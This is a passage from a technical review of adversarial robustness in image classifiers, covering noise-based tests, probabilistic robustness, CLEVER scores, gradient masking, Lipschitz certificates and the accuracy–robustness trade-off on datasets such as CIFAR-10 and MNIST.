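If errors in noise and errors under attack usually rise and fall together, a defence that moves errors farther from images should also improve accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues checked several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. Earlier work had shown that these defences only hid the gradients that attacks such as PGD follow. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Measuring accuracy in noise takes little compute and needs no gradients, so it could have raised doubts about these defences before anyone built a better attack.

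The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues would have failed the same test, although it resists small ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When Ford and colleagues turned a random 20% of pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network seems to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. If the threshold is 0.5, no change of up to 0.3 can push a black or white pixel across it, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of them across. Thresholding is very far from linear, so the half-space model does not describe this network.

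A defence that doesn't improve accuracy in noise is therefore suspect, but it may still be useful. Improvement in noise also doesn't carry over to every other change to an image. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark of common corruptions such as blur and snow, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, and training on noise with σ up to 0.1 raised it to 81.2%. On the most severe change of contrast, however, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% with adversarial training and to 19.4% with noise training.

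Training on noise also doesn't remove errors in noise. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, it was 99.4% and 62.2%. This resembles the robust generalisation gap of adversarial training, though no attacker is involved. The errors are spread over many images. For about 40% of test images, a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half the noisy copies of each of those images lie within 0.31 of an error.

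### Concentric spheres

The inequality works for noisy copies because the experimenter knows their distribution exactly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier built a classification task in which the distribution of all the inputs is known exactly. The inputs are points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the model must decide which sphere a point is on. A perfect classifier exists because the length of the input is enough to tell the spheres apart.

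Suppose a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere. Of all error regions of that size, the one farthest on average from the rest of the sphere is a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap covering a fraction μ starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the centre. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any model, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of this order.

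With n = 500 and an error rate of μ = 1%, the limit is about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000, to one in ten million, raises the limit only to about 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. A version of PGD that stayed on the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks, using three architectures and training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as a much simpler one.

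These results do not make adversarial examples unavoidable. One of the architectures squares its hidden units, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid, so Gilmer and colleagues could check it for errors exactly. With an unlimited supply of training points it learned a perfect boundary, which agrees with the theorem because a model with no errors has no nearest error. With a million points it made no errors in 20 million tests, yet the ellipsoid was wrong along most of its 500 axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reached near-perfect accuracy, with and without attacks, from a modest amount of data. Its method links points that are closer together than a threshold slightly above √2, which joins the inner sphere into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated.

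Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and test error seems to limit robust error much less for them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST that contains 1% of the images but lies an average distance of 6.59 from the images. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network, which got 0.7% of images wrong, were only 1.3 away on average. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated such limits from samples of several image collections and found a large gap between the limits and the best models of the time. Prescott and colleagues later raised the estimated limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 82% to more than 93%. The most robust model in Bunzel's analysis reaches about 75%. Nonzero test error therefore does not by itself explain today's robust error on clean photographs.

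Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied where errors lie in a controlled image task with approximately unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors were close to the true boundary between classes, but an attacker could find errors almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to realistic images removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. This supports Ford and colleagues' view that the errors found by noise and by attacks are closely connected, although the result depends on far more data than CIFAR-10 offers.

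### Random changes within the attack budget

Recent work often treats accuracy under random noise as a goal in itself. This goal, called probabilistic robustness, is the probability that a prediction stays correct when the input is changed at random, usually within the same budget as an attacker's. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a compromise between ordinary training, which is accurate but brittle, and adversarial training, which it describes as too conservative. The compromise requires a model to withstand most changes instead of all of them.

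Accuracy under random noise inside the budget gives only an upper bound on worst-case robustness. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, 99.3% of random changes left a correct answer correct, but only 6.3% of correct answers stayed correct under PGD. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also fitted a noise distribution to make the network fail as often as possible, and 91.0% of answers stayed correct under that noise. They prove that this third measure always lies between the other two, and equals worst-case robustness if the distribution can take any form, since it can then put all its weight on the single worst change.

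In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on both measures, using 229 models. The table shows some of their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10. The two columns for random changes give the percentage of such changes that leave a correct answer correct. The AutoAttack column gives accuracy on all test images.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Random changes up to 0.03 | Random changes up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
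|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 99.3% | 93.2% | 48.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

ALP is adversarial training with a penalty on the difference between the outputs for an original image and its attacked copy. AT-PR trains on attacked copies that have many other errors around them.

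These models barely differ under random changes of up to 0.03, the usual attack budget. The network trained on noise and the ALP network differ by 0.2 percentage points in the third column and by 48 in the last. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness as a side effect, while training on random noise gives almost no protection against strong attacks.

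The half-space model explains why the third column is so uninformative. Suppose an attacker can fool the earlier linear classifier, with its 3,072 equal weights, at some image by moving every value by 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. For uniform random changes of up to 8/255, the boundary is then 9.6 standard deviations away, so fewer than one noisy copy in 10²⁰ crosses it. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 random changes per image. Even if none causes an error, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) makes the related objection that no finite number of samples can verify a guarantee of probabilistic robustness.

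Ford and colleagues avoided this problem by raising the noise until 1% of copies failed. The column for changes of up to 0.12 shows the benefit of larger noise, clearly separating the adversarially trained networks from the other two. But it ranks the adversarially trained networks in the wrong order. Of the three, AT-PR does best in large noise and worst under AutoAttack. ALP does worst in large noise, yet 65% of its correct answers survive AutoAttack, compared with 51% for AT-PR. The separation also shrinks when the architecture changes. A large vision transformer with ordinary training kept 88% of its correct answers under random changes of up to 0.12, and one trained on noise kept 91%. Both had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

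Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improves resistance to attack, but they used much stronger noise than *PRBench* does. At σ = 0.4, their noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 22 in ℓ2, while the uniform noise in *PRBench* moves it by about 1.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a training method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness under Gaussian changes. They write the bound in terms of the divergence between two probability distributions, but those terms combine into something simpler:

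probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss under random changes) / (smallest loss at any error).

When a model trained with cross-entropy loss gives a wrong answer, it assigns the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss at an error is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 under random changes therefore guarantees that at least 98.6% of them cause no error. The method searches for harmful changes, as adversarial training does, but gives less weight to those with the highest loss. It consistently raised probabilistic robustness in the reported experiments. The bound doesn't limit how close an error can be, so a model can satisfy it and still have an error very close to the clean image.

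## Estimating robustness from gradients: the CLEVER score and Lipschitz certificates

Unlike a low average loss in random noise, a limit on how fast the model's scores can change rules out errors right beside the clean image, because the image must then change by some minimum amount before the model's answer can change. That limit is hard to establish.

### The guarantee

Suppose a model chooses class c for an input x. For a rival class j, let h(x) = g_c(x) − g_j(x) be the difference between the two scores, and let m be its value at x. If h has Lipschitz constant L in the ball of radius R around x, then every x′ in that ball satisfies

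h(x′) ≥ m − L‖x′ − x‖.

The right-hand side is positive while ‖x′ − x‖ is below m/L, and the model cannot score j above c while h is positive. So no change smaller than both m/L and R makes the model switch to j. Taking the smallest such radius over all rival classes covers every possible error.

With m = 2 and L = 4, the radius is 0.5, the standard ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. Suppose the slope measurement missed a small spot in the ball where h changes ten times as fast. The true L is then 40, and the guaranteed radius is only 0.05. The prediction may still be stable up to 0.5, since a steep spot need not change it.

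Rescaling the scores does not change the radius m/L. Multiplying them all by 10 turns m = 2 and L = 4 into m = 20 and L = 40, and the radius is still 0.5.

For an ℓ2 budget, L is the greatest length of the gradient of h in the ball. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the greatest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker can change every input value by the full budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves the guarantee for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 and extends it to ReLU networks, which have corners where the gradient does not exist.

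### How CLEVER estimates the constant

Nobody can check the gradient at every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Weng and colleagues estimate its greatest length from a sample instead, and they call the resulting robustness score CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). For one input and one rival class, the procedure is:

1. Compute the margin m at the input.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius 5 around the input, compute the length of the gradient of h at each, and keep the greatest.
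3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a probability distribution to these maxima and take its upper end as the estimate of L.
5. Divide m by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

CLEVER fits a distribution to the sampled maxima because the largest gradient norm in a sample is usually below the largest in the ball. By a theorem of extreme value theory, the rescaled maximum of many independent draws can approach only three families of distribution. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end, so it suits a bounded gradient norm. In a statistical test, the 500 maxima were consistent with this distribution for at least 93% of the images on every network.

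That test checks only the points that were drawn. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient length takes finitely many values, and that the chance of drawing each value is the fraction of the ball's volume where the gradient has that length. If the steepest region fills a billionth of the ball, there is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 draws miss it, and the fit then has no data from that region.

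In high dimensions, uniform draws also land almost entirely near the surface of the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all of them lie almost exactly 5 away, and practically none come within 0.5, because that region has only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume. Yet attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks in these experiments succeeded with average changes below 0.3.

### CLEVER scores compared with attacks

A valid guarantee cannot be larger than the change made by a successful attack. Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The table gives ℓ2 averages over 100 test images per dataset, excluding images the network already misclassified. Defensive distillation retrains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one, and a bounded ReLU limits each unit's output.

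| Network | Average change found by the attack | Average CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 |
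| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |

All eight scores are below the attack's average, as they should be. The two measures rank the networks in nearly the same order on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, where the plain convolutional network has the lowest score even though it needed the second-largest change.

When the attack had to reach a particular wrong class, some scores were too high. With a randomly chosen target class, the score exceeded the successful attack's change for 23% of images on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, and for 2% on MobileNet and ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, but it was larger elsewhere. For the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, with the second most probable class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the average successful change was 0.262, so treating the score as a safe radius would have overstated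 that radius by more than a factor of two.

Computing the CLEVER score is slow but feasible. A batch of 1,024 points took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 on one graphics card, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes per image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

### Gradient masking

Steep spots can also be hidden systematically. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The function rounds each input value up to the next of 255 levels. This hardly changes an image, but the function is flat between steps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant, although an attacker can fool it about as easily as before.

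A staircase has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it. Goodfellow makes the constant finite by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, their slope is 10¹². For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that any of the 512,000 draws has even one pixel value on a ramp is about 0.16%.

Goodfellow's other objection is that computers store numbers with finitely many digits, which change in jumps, so no function that a computer evaluates is both non-constant and Lipschitz continuous in the strict sense. This matters in practice when, for example, a sigmoid unit (whose output levels off at 0 and 1) saturates and its gradient rounds to zero. The CLEVER score does not reveal when this happens, so a user who sees a good score cannot tell a robust model from a failed measurement. Goodfellow points out that the score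 is only an estimate of a bound, not a bound itself.

These are cases of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them because they are too small, too noisy or point the wrong way. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that defences which rely on masking exploit weaknesses in particular attacks, and proposes treating masking as a measurable matter of degree. Masking can both make PGD fail and raise the CLEVER score, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that a model is robust. Accuracy under random noise remains a useful further check.

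### The reply to Goodfellow

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their network works. If they know that a staircase function h rounds the input to a network f, they can work around it. Rounding hardly changes an image, so h(x) ≈ x, and they can treat the derivative of h as 1. The procedure then rounds each random point as usual but takes the gradient of f at the rounded point. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already introduced this substitution to attack defences that mask gradients.

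They tested it on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet, with two masking steps in front of it. One cut each colour value from eight bits to three, and the other compressed the image as a JPEG. With the second most probable class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking steps no longer inflated the score. The attack needed an average change of 0.206 on the unmasked network.

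Weng and colleagues also note that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which avoids the saturation of the softmax function, and that random points can escape a small masked region around the image. These arguments answer the objection for masks that the user knows about and can replace, but not for a numerical failure that nobody has noticed. The corrected score also describes only the network behind the mask. In the complete system, with three bits per colour, an arbitrarily small change can push a value across a threshold and move it by an eighth of its range.

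The same paper tries a different estimate for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the gradient length b at the image itself and the greatest curvature a in the ball, which gives

h(x′) ≥ m − b r − a r²/2, where r = ‖x′ − x‖.

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the radius (−b + √(b² + 2am))/a. On a CIFAR-10 network, this radius averaged 0.036 for random target classes, compared with 0.049 for the original score and 0.264 for the attack. For the second most probable class, the new estimate was slightly higher than the original. It still relies on sampling, now to find the greatest curvature, so it has the same weakness as the original score.

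### Proven upper bounds

Any slope measured between two points in the ball is at most L, so dividing the margin m by a measured slope gives a radius that is either exactly m/L or too large. CLEVER's extrapolated estimate of L can be too low or too high. A certificate requires a proven upper bound on L.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but for deep networks this bound is far too large. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) obtains smaller bounds by using the fact that an attacker can change the image only slightly. Suppose the input to a hidden ReLU unit is 3 at the image and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance from the image. Within a ball of radius 0.5, the unit's input stays between 2 and 4. A ReLU has slope exactly 1 in that range, so the method can treat the unit as linear instead of allowing for every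 slope from 0 to 1. It computes such a range for each unit, layer by layer, and combines the slopes by solving one small optimisation problem per layer. Its running time grows in proportion to depth.

For a 30-layer network with random weights, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The most accurate version of the new method gave upper bounds of 1.8 million for a ball of radius 5, 0.009 for radius 1/25 and 0.0015 for radius 1/3,125. The gradient at the centre also has size 0.0015, and no valid upper bound can be lower, so the certified constant is practically exact in very small balls.

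Xu and Sivaranjani then compared certified constants with the results of attacks on two MNIST networks. Both networks have three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% test accuracy. They trained one normally and the other with a penalty on the Jacobian norm. They attacked the test images with 40 steps of PGD at eight ℓ2 radii and computed the constants in balls of the same sizes around 20 sampled images. The table gives the average constants over those 20 images.

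| ℓ2 radius | Constant, ordinary | Constant, Jacobian penalty | PGD failures, ordinary | PGD failures, Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |
| 1/128 | 25.9 | 17.2 | 1.99% | 1.88% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 2.11% | 1.94% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/4 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 4.60% | 2.70% |
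| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |

The network with the penalty has the smaller constant and the lower failure rate at every radius. Xu and Sivaranjani take this as evidence that their constants track robustness. But this compares only one pair of networks, and the size of the constant predicts the failure rate poorly. Between radius 1/8 and 1/2, the ordinary network's constant hardly changes while its failure rate more than triples. At radius 1/256, the constants differ by a factor of 2.4, but both failure rates are close to the networks' ordinary test error of about 2%. The constant doesn't account for the margin of each image, which determines whether a given slope can cause a failure.

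The constant L applies to the whole list of scores, and the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the list, so a margin of m gives a certified radius of m/(√2 L). This radius also depends on the ball in which L holds. One sampled image has a margin of about 0.97. In the ball of radius 1/2, its constant is 60 and the certified radius is only 0.011. In the ball of radius 1/64, the constant drops to 35 and the formula gives 0.020, but the constant holds only inside that ball, so the certified radius is 1/64, or about 0.016.

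For the 20 images, the best certified radius averaged 0.012. This is about six times the average from the product of the layers' constants, but it amounts to a change of only about three brightness steps in a single pixel. None of the 20 images has a certificate at radius 1/32, where PGD made the network fail on only 1.94% of test images. At that radius the method gives almost no useful upper limit on robust error, even though its constants are much better than earlier ones.

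### Normalisation layers and depth

Xu and Sivaranjani's method covers plain feed-forward networks. Many image classifiers also contain normalisation layers, and in these networks a small Lipschitz constant for each layer's weights does not guarantee a small constant overall. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalisation can grow at least as fast as C·e^(γD), where D is the number of layers and C and γ are positive constants. This can happen even if every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths, and even without activation functions.

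For example, a batch of two examples with two features each can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix with one column per feature. Each layer rotates the matrix and then divides each column by its length. This simplified batch normalisation does not subtract the mean, but the theorem extends to the full version. After a division both columns have length 1, so the squares of all entries add up to 2, and a rotation preserves that sum. The column lengths a and b before the next division therefore satisfy a² + b² = 2, so ab is at most 1.

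The determinant of the matrix measures how far the columns are from being parallel. Each layer multiplies the determinant's size by 1/(ab), so it never shrinks, and with suitable rotations it doubles at every layer. If the columns start parallel, the determinant is zero and they remain parallel. If the determinant starts at one millionth and doubles at every layer, it is close to 1 after about 20 layers. Two batches that differed by about a millionth then give completely different outputs.

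Soleymani and colleagues show that an exponential constant can let tiny input changes flip a classifier's answer, rather than only making certificates pessimistic. They add a final linear layer to the same network and obtain a classifier that has a substantial margin at one input, but whose answer there flips under a perturbation exponentially small in the depth.

The theorem is about the worst case, with weights chosen in the proof to produce the growth. In the accompanying experiment, the output differences between randomly chosen nearby inputs hardly grew with depth, so sampling would have missed the instability. The theorem also treats a whole batch as the input, so it does not directly cover trained networks that normalise new images with stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics, as they usually do.

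Soleymani and colleagues use the same mechanism to make a prediction about ordinary images. The rows of pixels in a photograph are nearly combinations of a few basic patterns, so noise that introduces new patterns should do more harm than noise that only changes the strength of existing ones. On a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-10, noise that introduced new patterns lowered accuracy, confidence and margins much more than equally strong noise of the other type.

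### Confident predictions in steep regions

A confident prediction does not rule out steep regions nearby. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that for any M, δ > 0 and L, there is a classifier and an input with a score margin above M, a loss below δ and a local Lipschitz constant above L.

Two examples with a single input x show that a large Lipschitz constant is compatible with a nearby error but does not prove that there is one. First, let the margin be 10 + 0.1 sin(100,000x). At x = 0 the margin is 10, the cross-entropy loss is 0.00005 and the slope is 10,000, so the certified radius is 0.001. But the margin never falls below 9.9, so the classifier gives the same answer everywhere. Now let the margin fall in a straight line from 10 at x = 0 to −10 at x = 0.001. The margin and loss at x = 0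 are the same as before, but the certified radius is 0.0005 and there is an error just beyond it. The theorem concerns constructed classifiers, so experiments are needed to find out how often trained networks behave like the second example.

Asante and colleagues use the result to decide which training images to attack, because adversarial training takes a lot of computation. They change each image in ways that preserve its class, such as mirroring or cropping, and divide the change in the model's scores by the change in the image. This ratio cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant of a ball that contains both versions. Attacking only the 20–30% of images with the highest ratios gave robust accuracy comparable to or better than other adversarial training methods. The ratio is less informative about robustness under a small attack budget, because a mirrored photograph is usually much farther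 from the original than any attacked copy.

### Networks with a small constant by design

One can also fix the Lipschitz constant before training instead of estimating it afterward. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to build the network only from orthogonal matrices and ReLU functions. Both have a constant of 1, so the product bound is also 1 at any depth.

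Training would normally push the weights away from orthogonality, so engineers build it into the layer. One method, the Cayley transform, starts from a matrix B whose transpose is −B and computes

W = (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. Training can then adjust B freely. Another, Björck orthogonalisation, repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Applied to the single number 0.5, this gives 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98, and continues towards 1.

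Computing the certificate then takes a single pass through the network. An image with a score margin of 0.97, like the MNIST image above, has a certified radius of 0.97/√2 = 0.69 if L = 1. However, a network with L = 1 can reach that margin only if the image is at least 0.69 from the boundary, which makes such networks harder to train. For an image 0.5 from the boundary between two classes, the margin is at most 0.71 and the network can give the correct class a probability of at most 67%. Cross-entropy training therefore keeps pushing the boundary away from images the network already classifies correctly, which may worsen its classification of others. With L = 32, the margin at the same image can reach 22.6 and the loss can be practically zero.

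This is why the choice of L affects a network's accuracy and robustness, although rescaling a finished network changes neither. Chiron and colleagues found that a network with L = 1 was much less accurate than one with L = 32. Their training method, LiST, chooses L automatically. After each pass through the training data, it computes the number T that the scores must be divided by for the network's stated probabilities to match its accuracy, and then divides L by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so L shrinks. Runs that started from four different values of L settled at the same one.

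Fixing L removes the enormous factors that make the product bound useless for ordinary deep networks, but the resulting certificate is exact only if the margin falls at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the nearest boundary. Orthogonal layers help because they do not shrink the signal, whereas every ReLU unit that outputs zero discards part of it. If the margin falls at only half the permitted rate in every direction, the nearest error is at least twice as far away as the certified radius. An image with a certified radius of 0.3 would then count as a failure at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, even though no attack within that budget could change its classification.

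## Whether stability costs accuracy: separated image datasets and local Lipschitz constants

Chiron and colleagues lost accuracy when they held a network's Lipschitz constant at 1, and other ways of making models stable also reduce accuracy. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, for example, usually lowers test accuracy by about ten percentage points. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers with ordinary training and found that smaller input changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ change needed is about 0.046 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%.

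Researchers disagree about whether the data make this loss of accuracy unavoidable or current training methods cause it. If training methods are the cause, better ones might produce models that are both stable and accurate.

### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a task in which stability and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One input value, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d values are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

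With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these weak values has the same sign as y only 51% of the time. But their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y for 99.9% of inputs. A classifier that uses the average is therefore far more accurate than one that uses x₁.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak value towards the wrong class, so that each has mean −0.03y. The average of the weak values then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same budget cannot change the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1.

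No classifier can avoid this. After the attack, an input with a correct x₁ looks exactly like an unaltered input of the opposite class with a wrong x₁. Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% test accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, and can therefore follow x₁ on at most a fifth of them. Following x₁ is the right choice on attacked inputs with a correct x₁, which make up 95% of the attacked data, so the classifier is right on at most a fifth of these, or 19% of all inputs. In general, if the test accuracy is 1 − δ, the robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so the limit is 76% at 96% test accuracy. The classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with and without the attack.

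More data does not remove the conflict between stability and accuracy, because the conflict is a property of the distribution. In experiments on MNIST images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary test accuracy when the training set was small and reduced it when the training set was large. They suggest that attacked images add helpful variety to a small training set, whereas a large one contains enough examples for an ordinary network to learn weak but useful features, which adversarial training rules out.

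### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which split robust error into test error and boundary error, turns the split into a training method called TRADES. The method minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where L is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) is the list of class probabilities and the maximum runs over all x′ within the budget of x. The first term stands in for test error. The other penalises any difference between the outputs at x and x′, whether or not the prediction is correct, so it stands in for instability. The paper proves that a two-class version of this loss bounds how far robust error can exceed the lowest achievable test error. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, the bound was about 1.2% and the measured robust error about 0.6%.

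Raising the weight 1/λ buys robustness at a growing price. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, with PGD as the attack:

| Weight 1/λ | Test accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 raised accuracy under attack by 15 points and lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raised accuracy under attack by one point and lowered test accuracy by two. On MNIST, where the attack budget was 0.1, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered test accuracy by only 0.25 points.

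*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* gives a two-class problem on which always answering "positive" has the lowest error under attack. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and their true class alternates between stripes of width ε. An attacker with budget ε can push any input into the next stripe, so a perfect classifier has a robust error of 100%, against 50% for the constant one. But the perfect classifier's answers are counted as wrong only because they are compared with the labels from before the attack. The altered input belongs to the other class, so the classifier's new answer is correct and the example breaks the truth-proximity assumption. Its relevance to photographs therefore depends on how far apart the classes of photographs are.

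### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured this distance in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found in four image collections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes.

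| Dataset | Training image to training image of another class | Test image to training image of another class | r (half the smaller distance) | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few images, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels. For CIFAR-10, r is more than three times the usual budget.

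Separation guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Let X_i be the set of all possible inputs of class i. Yang and colleagues define one score per class,

f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r,

and choose the class with the lowest score. Moving x by a distance s changes its distance to any set by at most s, so every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. For an input of class y, the score f_y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. If an attacker moves the input by less than r, f_y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier therefore gives the right answer at x and everywhere closer than r, and its test error and its robust error are both zero. The proof works in any norm.

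*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that if two training points of different classes are very close, any classifier with no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

The theorem does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because their task is not r-separated. Gaussian values can be arbitrarily large or small, so the two classes overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on image benchmarks is not intrinsic.

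One of their control experiments shows that their measurements are weaker evidence for this than they look. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was still 0.125, so r was twice the budget. The theorem therefore guarantees that some function robustly fits all the random labels, although that function could not predict the labels of new images.

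On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ distance from a training image to the nearest image of another class is 0.479, and it is 0.476 when the labels are random. If an image's nearest neighbours usually belonged to its own class, the distance would be noticeably larger with the true labels, as it is on MNIST (0.990 against 0.902). CIFAR-10 images that are close in ℓ∞ are therefore hardly more likely to share a class, so a classifier built from distances to the training images would probably do badly on new images.

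### Which training methods gave small local constants

Yang and colleagues then looked at what training actually produces. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the x′ that maximises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and averaged the results over the images. This gives an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant at the radius that the attacker can use.

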